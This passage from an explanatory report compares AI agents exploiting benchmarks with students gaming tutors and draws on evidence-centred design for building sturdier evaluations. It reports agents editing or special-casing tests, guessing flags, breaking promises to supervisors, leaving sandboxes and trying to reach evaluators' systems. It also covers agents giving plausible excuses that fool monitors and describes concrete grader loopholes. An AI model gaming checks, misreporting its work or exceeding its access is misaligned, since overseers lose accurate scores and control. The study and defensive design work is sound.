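| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The averages combine models that behaved differently. Of the five models that each attempted 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, only OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests without a proper fix, which it did on five tasks (1 per cent). On CVE-Bench, the successful exploits were concentrated in particular tasks, where several models had found a loophole.

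SWE-bench Verified was one of the benchmarks that BenchJack could exploit almost completely, yet CAISI found successful exploits in only about 0.3 per cent of runs. CAISI's models were older, and nobody had asked them to look for exploits. Its graders also blocked some attempts. For example, several agents edited the tests used to score their work, but the grader restored the originals first.

Agents tried many more exploits than they got to work. In Cybench, an agent has to find a "flag", a secret string of characters. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis of guessing tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 tasks, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none ever guessed correctly.

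*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines attempts to cheat in security tests. In these tests, an agent must hack a simulated system to find a flag while following set rules and staying within a defined scope. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke a rule or went outside the scope. Common examples were searching the internet for a solution, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

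Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted it to. More capable models did not consistently try more or less often than weaker ones. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training strongly influence how often it tries. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the models also differ in many other ways.

AISI staff read transcripts before publishing results, and as far as they know, no model has raised its reported score by cheating. AISI's rates can't be compared directly with CAISI's, which count only successful exploits, including those that no rule forbids.

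### Tasks with no honest solution

Deciding whether an agent has exploited a task can require a lot of judgement. *ImpossibleBench*, a study that CAISI attributes to researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, avoids most of that judgement by using programming tasks that an agent can't pass honestly.

The researchers changed the automatic tests for ordinary tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected result changed and one with an added test that conflicted with an existing one. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, they checked that neither the original fix nor an unchanged program could pass.

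The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions were to follow the written description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeyed would fail the tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

Five leading models passed between 39 per cent (OpenAI's o3) and 76 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-5) of tasks based on SWE-bench with one changed result. GPT-5 passed 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other, but only 2.9 per cent of a set of shorter programming problems with one changed result. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave a special answer when a test was running.

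On the shorter problems, the wording of the instructions greatly affected pass rates. GPT-5 passed 92 per cent of contradictory tests under looser instructions that also prohibited editing the tests, but only 1 per cent under the strictest wording. The rate for o3 fell from more than 85 per cent to 33 per cent. On the longer tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

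The strict instructions gave the agent an acceptable way to finish without passing the tests, which may explain much of the improvement. They also warned it that some tests might be wrong, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

*ImpossibleBench* also doesn't show directly that impossible tasks make agents exploit more, because it has no matching cheating rate for the original tasks. As a rough comparison, CAISI's review found no case in which GPT-5 passed an ordinary SWE-bench Verified task by tailoring its code to the tests. But SWE-bench normally hides those tests from the agent, whereas *ImpossibleBench* reveals them, so the difference in cheating could come from the impossible tasks, the visible tests or both.

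AISI once accidentally made a security test impossible by setting it up incorrectly. The model tried repeatedly to get round the problem, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage or leak, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A single case can't show that the broken task caused this behaviour, since models also tried to cheat on tasks that worked.

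### How exploited runs change a score

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had serious trouble scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

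GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of exploited runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
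| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting an exploited run as a success assumes the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a failure assumes it could not. Excluding exploited runs avoids both assumptions but left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

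METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend in AI progress that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

The same choice arises with students who guess rapidly on a test, but it usually has a smaller effect. METR's measure is much more sensitive to it because the measure depends heavily on a few long tasks and, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit.

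### What transcripts and confessions reveal

Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read, so evaluators increasingly use language models as monitors. *ImpossibleBench* is a useful test of these monitors because every passing transcript contains an exploit. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of exploits on the shorter problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the longer tasks.

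A monitor with the lower detection rates would make exploitation look much rarer than it is. If it raised no false alarms and flagged 10 per cent of runs, the true rate would be between 15 and 24 per cent. False alarms would raise the reported rate. They matter most when exploitation is rare, as with the gaming detectors that mostly flagged clips an expert considered innocent. CAISI's human checks removed false alarms from its figures but could not find cases the monitor had missed.

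A search can also miss transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Because the environment was faulty, the cases are not clear examples of a model looking for an easier route.

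Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

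Asking an agent whether it cheated is less reliable than reading the transcript. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently report their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but called it acceptable. AISI notes that models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, so a false answer is not always evidence of deceit.

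The model's written reasoning also has gaps, since the models AISI tested often did not discuss the cheating action. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, decides how much reasoning to write before each action and seldom wrote any before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in two versions of o3 from different points in its training. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the models mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. A monitor that looked only for explicit reasoning about the grader would have missed some of these actions.

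METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, partly because OpenAI had avoided penalising the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Baker's group would have had the same difficulty interpreting a drop in gaming if it had relied on its detector to judge whether Scooter, the animated dog, reduced gaming.

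### Why the agent matters as well as the environment

The *ImpossibleBench* rates of 39 to 76 per cent come from different models working on the same tasks, so the environment can't explain the whole range. Rates for successive Claude models differ by an even larger factor. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, while the later Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent.

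These tests measured whether a model stayed within its limits, which is related to, but different from, whether it exploits a task for points. The improvement may also be smaller in ordinary use. Suspicion of being in a test appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Models may differ partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model trained this way comes to follow the grader's preferences when they differ from those of its developers or users.

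Behaviour alone usually can't settle this, because the grader normally rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

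The table shows how often an early and a late version from a training run of o3 broke their promise in this test.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. It had already been breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so the documents did not make it less honest. It broke the promise much less often when the documents indicated that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

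The researchers also tested the models on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little when the other three conflicted with each other, so the later models were not simply becoming more responsive to any documents they had read.

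The rise was weaker and less certain in some of the tests. The training run also did not include safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. But the same method also identified a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its tests. On one style choice, this model's behaviour shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The increase was smaller for a second model, from 2 points to 15.

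### Comparing agents with students

None of these studies compares agents with students who game a tutor, so the comparison is an inference from two separate bodies of research.

Many of the features that students and agents exploit exist for a good reason, including a tutor's hints, the internet access that lets agents install software, and immediate feedback. The *ImpossibleBench* agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed, much as a tutor's students see which entries are wrong. Guessing works badly in either setting when there are too many possible answers, as with CAISI's flags.

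A student can exploit how a tutor marks answers but can't normally change it. An agent that writes and runs code may be able to alter the grader itself. A single change can then raise the agent's score on every task, whereas a student who clicks through hints has to do so again on the next step.

The final result doesn't show how a student or an agent reached it. Cognitive Tutors partly compensate by giving credit only for correct first tries. Benchmarks that report only whether an agent passed have no such safeguard, even though the transcript often contains evidence of how it passed.

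Both students and agents also seem to look for shortcuts where honest work is hardest. Students tend to game the system on the steps they know least well. When METR left out the runs with exploits, it had no data for several long tasks, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol had used an exploit in every attempt at them. However, long tasks may have more loopholes, and METR's results can't separate the effect of loopholes from the effect of difficulty.

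Unclear or broken tasks may also provoke exploitation. Students gamed more in algebra lessons with unclear hints and icons, but this is a correlation across about 21 lessons. The evidence for agents is stronger in one respect, because *ImpossibleBench* gave the same model the same tasks and changed only the instructions. However, those changes concerned what the agent should do when it can't pass honestly, not how clearly the task was explained. AISI's broken task was a more extreme case than any in the tutor studies, where a confused student could always get the correct answer from the last hint.

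Exploitation seems to relate to ability differently in agents than in students. The frequent gamers in the 2004 classroom study knew very little at the start. Clicking through hints takes no mathematical skill, so weak students could do it as easily as strong ones and had more reason to. But exploiting an agent's environment can take considerable skill. In CAISI's review, only GPT-5 and o3, two of the more capable models, solved Cybench tasks by finding answers online.

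More capable models also tended to have higher exploitation rates in *ImpossibleBench*, although newer Claude models had lower rates than an older one. AISI found no clear trend, but it counts attempts, whereas *ImpossibleBench* and CAISI's main figures count successes. These results could be consistent if capability mainly affects which exploits succeed, while training affects how often a model tries them. Capability could also reduce exploitation on easier tasks, because a model that can do the work has less need to exploit the environment.

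The harm also differs, because a student who copies an answer misses a chance to learn, while an agent usually doesn't learn from an evaluation and mainly harms people who rely on the score. CAISI adds that exploitation makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. An agent can do further harm if it reaches systems outside the test, as AISI's model tried to do.

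If the grader gives full marks to an exploit during training, the training makes the agent more likely to use it again. A tutor's skill bars are only one influence on a student, whereas developers can use a score to change an agent's behaviour directly, over a very large number of attempts. An agent trained on tasks with the same flaws as its test may therefore have practised exploiting them many times before the test begins.

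## Designing an environment whose score reflects the intended skill

Evidence-centered design is a method in educational testing for connecting a score with the skill it is supposed to reflect. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed it in the late 1990s at the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher. It treats a test as an argument from the few things a student does in the test to a conclusion about what the student can do in general. Setting out that argument also helps a designer find where a student could score well without using the intended skill.

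### Claim, evidence and task

*Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) compares a test with a trial. In its example, a witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after one was stolen. This supports the claim that she stole the car, but a friend might have lent her a different one. Similarly, a right answer on a test supports the claim that a student has the intended skill, but it can have another explanation.

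The designer answers three questions that *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* (Mislevy and Haertel, 2006) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick: what knowledge or skill the test should assess, what behaviour would reveal it, and what task would bring out that behaviour. The answers become a student model, an evidence model and a task model. The student model represents the knowledge or skill as one or more variables, such as the probability that a student knows a skill. The evidence model combines a procedure for scoring each piece of work with a statistical model, such as knowledge tracing, that turns the scores into an estimate of those variables. The task model covers what the student sees, what help is available and what form the answer takes.

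The table applies this to the blimp problem and to a test in which an AI agent repairs software.

| | Blimp problem | Software repair | How an unintended route enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The student can turn a description into a linear formula | The agent can find and fix faults in programs | The claim leaves open what help is allowed |
| Evidence | A correct formula on the first try, without a hint | A program that behaves correctly after the change | The scoring rule also credits other behaviour, such as copying the last hint or passing an incomplete set of tests |
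| Task | A story, an empty cell and a hint button | A faulty program, a command line and internet access | The environment supplies the answer, in a hint or a later version of the program |

A designer can often address the same exploit by changing the task, the evidence, or the claim. For the bottom-out hint, the designer could change the task by removing the button, or change the evidence by giving credit only for first attempts. The designer could also leave both alone and claim only that the student finished the lesson.

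Mislevy and Haertel discuss the opposite error at more length. A task usually requires skills besides the intended one, so a student who has the intended skill may still fail. For example, a student who can write formulas may do badly on the blimp problem because of weak reading. Gaming is an alternative explanation for a good result rather than a bad one, but in both cases the designer's job is to choose task features that rule out the alternative explanation.

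### Listing what each feature gives away

Once the claim is settled, the designer can list what each feature of the environment would give an examinee who lacks the skill. Shao and colleagues sort these weaknesses in agent tests into five kinds and suggest remedies. The tutor column below extends their scheme to the shortcuts that students use.

| What the environment exposes | Agent test | Tutor | Remedy in an agent test |
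|---|---|---|---|
| A source of the answer | A published solution | The bottom-out hint | Disguise where the task came from |
| Hidden material | Test files the agent can read | Students can't normally reach it | Store it separately |
| How the tasks are generated | A visible seed for random numbers | Old problems that come round again | Hide or vary the settings |
| Feedback | Repeated scores that reveal the target | Immediate marking of each guess | Limit what the feedback reveals |
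| The grader | Full marks for an empty submission | Credit for a copied answer | Check submissions and try to fool the grader before release |

Waiting for suspicious behaviour instead is risky, because an exploit can look like competent work. In one of Shao and colleagues' test cases, an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round, and then picked the best option every time. In another, the task was to work out which variables caused which, but the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. A reviewer looking for forbidden file access would have found none in either solution.

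Tutor research and agent audits both supply entries for a checklist for environment design, but the evidence that a systematic check improves a test comes from agent practice. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled a checklist from known faults, existing good practice and their own experience, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it, and seven had graders that did not reliably recognise success.

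Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, the test of known security flaws, and removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Much of the overestimate came from one scoring rule. To detect an attack that makes a database pause, the grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused.

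### Running the test without the skill

A no-skill baseline is the score of an examinee that cannot have the intended skill, such as a program that does nothing or guesses at random. Measuring it takes little effort and can expose a serious fault in the test before any real examinee takes it.

In 38 per cent of the tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes the agent on these tasks if the booking database is unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38 per cent, more than the 35 per cent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent that replied with the entire database passed another 2 per cent of the tasks, because the grader only checked whether the right text appeared somewhere in the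 reply.

An agent that only matches the 38 per cent baseline may still be useful, because the total score doesn't show which tasks it passed. Suppose two agents each pass 50 of 100 tasks, of which 38 are impossible requests. One passes 35 of the impossible requests and 15 of the other 62 tasks, while the other passes 12 and 38. On the tasks that require some action, their success rates are 24 and 61 per cent. Subtracting 38 from both scores would still leave them equal. It is better to report the two kinds of task separately, or to require the agent to look up the ticket and explain the refusal.

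In a tutor that scores first attempts, a program that clicked through every hint would finish every problem but get no credit. A program that picked at random from menus of four would be right on about a quarter of its first tries. The case for using such programs as baselines in tutors rests on reasoning about how tutors work, whereas agent evaluators have used baselines to find real faults.

The best baseline depends on the claim being tested. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science. It compares the agents with a baseline that only tunes the existing method's settings, because tuning could raise the score without a new idea. A low baseline score is still only weak evidence that the environment measures the intended skill, since the baseline covers only the shortcuts someone thought to program.

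### Checking that tasks are clear and solvable

The checklist recommends an oracle solver, a program that carries out a known solution from start to finish. If the solver fails, the task or the grader is broken. The designer should also look for odd results in a pilot. If all agents fail an easy task, it may be impossible. Agents that succeed only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

A task can also break after release. OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use, relied on live websites, and by the time Zhu and colleagues studied it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. The researchers estimate that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Using saved copies of the sites would have prevented the problem.

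The case for solvable tasks therefore rests on agent practice. The main evidence that clarity also matters comes from tutor research, and it is only correlational.

Some tasks will be faulty despite these checks, so the examinee needs an honest way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* let agents report a faulty task and end the attempt. On the longer programming tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. A tutor with first-attempt scoring already has something similar, because a stuck student can take the last hint and move on without credit.

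### Closing routes that honest examinees do not need

Before removing a feature, the designer has to find out what honest examinees use it for. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre did this for internet access. Its agents mostly used the internet to install software. In security tests, some also consulted documentation or a public database of factorised numbers, which is legitimate help with a code-breaking puzzle. CAISI decided to run coding tests offline, and to allow software installation and access to approved sites in security tests.

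Blocking a way to cheat can also make the legitimate task harder. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from agents cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss, though agents could still write code that treated the tests as special cases. Feedback involves a similar trade-off. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

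A randomised trial of a tutor supports the same caution. Withholding help until the end of a problem set probably made the average student learn less. Because a tutor has to teach as well as measure, its designer has more reason to keep the help and change the scoring. A test that only measures can drop the help, unless it is meant to measure performance with help.

### Stating the rules

CAISI recommends stating every rule that the evaluator intends to enforce, and no others. Its own earlier instructions for CVE-Bench broke this principle in two ways. They prohibited looking up any further information about a security flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers do. They also did not require the agent to use that flaw, so an agent could pass by crashing the server another way. The new instructions allow agents to inspect the source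 code, prohibit looking up analyses of the flaw, and warn that causing the required effect by another method counts as failure.

Without clear rules, a score partly measures how a test-taker interprets the instructions. If a cautious model avoids the internet while another uses it freely, the difference in their scores has little to do with skill. Clear rules also make exploits easier to recognise. CAISI's transcript reviewers raised fewer false alarms once they had the reworded rules.

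Stating a rule does not ensure that agents or students will follow it. In *ImpossibleBench*, the instructions told agents not to modify the tests, yet editing them was the main way the Claude models passed tasks with contradictory tests. Students in ASSISTments mostly continued their behaviour after a warning about guessing or hints. The reasons for stating rules come from agent practice and fairness, and tutor research gives little reason to expect that a rule alone will change behaviour.

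### Reading transcripts, and how many flags are right

Both fields have found exploitation by reading records of what students and models did. CAISI deliberately had its language-model reviewers flag too much at first, such as every internet search, because people checking the flagged cases can discard false alarms but won't see the cases that the reviewers missed. It then refined the criteria, added examples of what should and shouldn't count, and gave the reviewers each task's intended solution. It also combines the judgements of several models, since any single model is occasionally wrong.

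Even a fairly accurate monitor can raise many false alarms when most runs are clean. If 50 of 1,000 runs are exploited, a monitor that catches 80 per cent of exploited runs and wrongly flags 4 per cent of clean ones would flag 40 exploited runs and 38 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean runs | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| All runs | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

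Only 40 of the 78 flags (51 per cent) are correct. That is accurate enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but not for failing an examinee automatically. The ten exploits the monitor missed are also hard to find. A person who read 100 of the unflagged transcripts at random would expect to find about one of them.

The proportion of correct flags depends heavily on how common exploitation is. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports a rate of 0.3 per cent for Cybench. At that rate, in every 1,000 runs the same monitor would flag two or three exploited runs and about 40 clean ones, so roughly one flag in 18 would be correct.

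This can make a monitor's published accuracy misleading. Shao and colleagues tested their monitor on 53 hand-labelled transcripts, of which 38 contained an exploit. It found 29 of the 38 and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 clean ones, so 94 per cent of its flags were right. If it performed equally well on 1,000 runs, 50 of which contained exploits, it would flag about 38 exploited runs and 158 clean ones, and only 19 per cent of its flags would be right. Twelve clean transcripts are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, but the 94 per cent figure clearly depends on exploits being so common in the sample.

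If the monitor's error rates are known, an evaluator can estimate how common exploitation is without reading every transcript:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the monitor in the table, this gives (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or 5 per cent, which is the true rate. The estimate applies to the whole set of runs and doesn't show which of them involved exploitation.

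### Checking the monitor again

The formula fails if the error rates were measured on easier tasks. Suppose the monitor catches only 45 per cent of exploits on a harder set of tasks, while the true rate of exploitation and the false alarm rate stay the same. It will flag about 6 per cent of runs, and an evaluator who still assumes a detection rate of 80 per cent will estimate that 2.7 per cent are exploited, about half the true figure. A drop of this size is realistic, since the monitors' detection rates in *ImpossibleBench* fell by a similar amount between the short problems and the longer tasks.

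For some of the exploits the monitor missed, the agent gave a plausible excuse. In one task, an agent had to make a program use the new names of two database settings instead of the old ones, but a contradictory test required the old name to take priority. The agent first wrote the correct version. When the test failed, it reversed the order and justified the change as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

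Tutor research gives the strongest support for revalidation, because researchers have followed detectors across lessons, tutors and years and seen several fail. Shao and colleagues, who evaluate agents, likewise recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, surrounding software or grader change. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated transcript scanners against human labels on a representative sample. Its guidance is mainly for simpler tests without agents, but it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

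Such a check can require reading many runs. To measure a detection rate of about 80 per cent to within 10 points either way, an evaluator needs about 60 exploited runs. If 5 per cent of runs are exploited, the evaluator must label about 1,200 to find them. Deliberately impossible tasks provide exploited runs with less labelling, because every pass is an exploit. But a monitor that detects those exploits may still miss the ones that agents use on ordinary tasks, so evaluators also need some labels from the real test.

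### Comparing the score with an external criterion

None of these checks directly shows that a high score goes with the skill. For a tutor, researchers can compare the score with a paper test that has no hints or immediate feedback. Tutor research supports this step well. Without the tests that students took before and after the lessons, Huang and colleagues would not have discovered that their gaming detector was misleading.

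People who evaluate agents can rerun a task with a known shortcut removed. Shao and colleagues define score inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. On a set of science questions drawn from published papers, agents often found the original paper and copied its solution. Their scores were 0.447 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they worked without the source. In another case, an empty submission had received full marks, so the inflation was 1. Shao and colleagues could measure inflation in only five cases, so we can infer little about the typical benchmark.

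A rerun is a less independent check than a paper test because it removes one known route and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. Blocking the source paper may also block background reading that an honest researcher would do. A better criterion would be new tasks without published answers, in a different environment and with a different grader. *Automating ML for Science* partly meets this criterion, since a separate agent calculates the final score on data the examinee never saw, using standard code instead of anything the examinee wrote.

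### Scoring the exploited runs

Despite these precautions, an evaluator may find exploits after the test. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once each and passes 120, and reviewers confirm that 24 of those passes relied on exploits.

| Treatment of the 24 runs | Calculation | Score | What the score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 120 / 200 | 60% | How often the agent satisfies this grader by any route |
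| Count them as failures | 96 / 200 | 48% | How often the agent passed without a confirmed exploit |
| Drop them | 96 / 176 | 54.5% | How often the agent passed on the remaining tasks |

The 60 per cent is a poor measure of the intended skill, though it may help show how easily an agent can satisfy the grader. The 48 per cent is a conservative measure of the skill, because the agent might have solved some of the 24 tasks honestly if it had tried. The 48 per cent is the natural score to report if the rules said beforehand that exploits count as failures.

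The 54.5 per cent applies to the whole test only if the agent would have passed about 13 of the 24 tasks without exploiting them, the same proportion as in the rest. If it tended to exploit tasks it couldn't solve, the figure is too high. Dropping runs also means different agents are scored on different tasks, which weakens any comparison between them.

The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the 24 tasks again. If the agent then passes 6, its score is 102 out of 200, or 51 per cent. When a rerun isn't possible, publishing all three figures at least lets readers see how much the score depends on the choice.

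Even the 48 per cent may be too high if the reviewers missed some exploits. If their monitor caught 80 per cent of exploits, there were probably about 30 exploited passes and only 90 honest ones, for a score of 45 per cent. The 48 per cent could also be too low, because the agent may have used some of its 80 failed attempts on exploits that did not work.

CAISI suggests discarding exploited runs if they are rare, and building automatic failure into the scoring if they are common. When they are rare, the choice hardly changes the score. With 2 exploited passes among the 120, the score would be 59 per cent if the evaluator counted them as failures and 59.6 per cent if the evaluator dropped them. An automatic rule needs a more accurate monitor than the one in the example, or it will fail many legitimate runs.

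### When finding the shortcut is the skill

One objection is that finding a shortcut can take ability. A programmer who looks for an existing fix before writing a new one is working sensibly, and an agent that does the same might be more useful than one that starts from scratch. An evaluator who calls this cheating could be penalising good judgement.

The objection's strength depends on what the test is meant to show about the student. Mislevy and Riconscente give the example of a test that requires formulas. If remembering them is part of the skill, the designer should not supply them, because a formula sheet would give students an unintended route to the answer. If the test is meant to show that students can use formulas in practical situations, the sheet is a reasonable aid and makes the test better.

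For an agent, a useful check is whether the route it took would exist in the situation the claim is about. Software libraries will be available at work, so an agent that finds a suitable one has shown a relevant skill. An agent that copies a fix from a later version of the program has shown that it can search, but not that it could deal with a new fault, for which no fixed version would exist. Similarly, in a security test, crashing a server by flooding it with requests supports the claim that the agent can take the server down, but not the claim that it can use a particular flaw.

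Students' workarounds can be ingenious, but they should not raise a score meant to measure knowledge of the subject. In the calculus tutor, for example, some students found that they could get free help by selecting a step and then cancelling it. An evaluator who wants to measure the ability to find loopholes can do so separately, as *ImpossibleBench* does. If a single score mixes the two abilities, a high result could reflect either knowledge of the subject or skill at getting round the test.

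The rules need to settle this before the test, partly out of fairness to examinees that would have used the route if they had known it was allowed. Another reason is that the evaluator has a stake in the answer. In the example above, a developer promoting its model would prefer 60 per cent and a competitor would prefer 48, and either could find a principle to justify its choice after seeing the results. Medical and psychological researchers limit this kind of choice by registering their methods in advance, which the International Network calls best practice for AI evaluations too.

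No list of rules will cover every way to score well without the intended skill. If an agent finds one that the rules allow, it is unfair to accuse it of cheating, but the evaluator doesn't have to accept the score as evidence of the skill. The evaluator can report that the agent followed the rules and that the task failed to measure the skill, then fix the task before testing the next agent.
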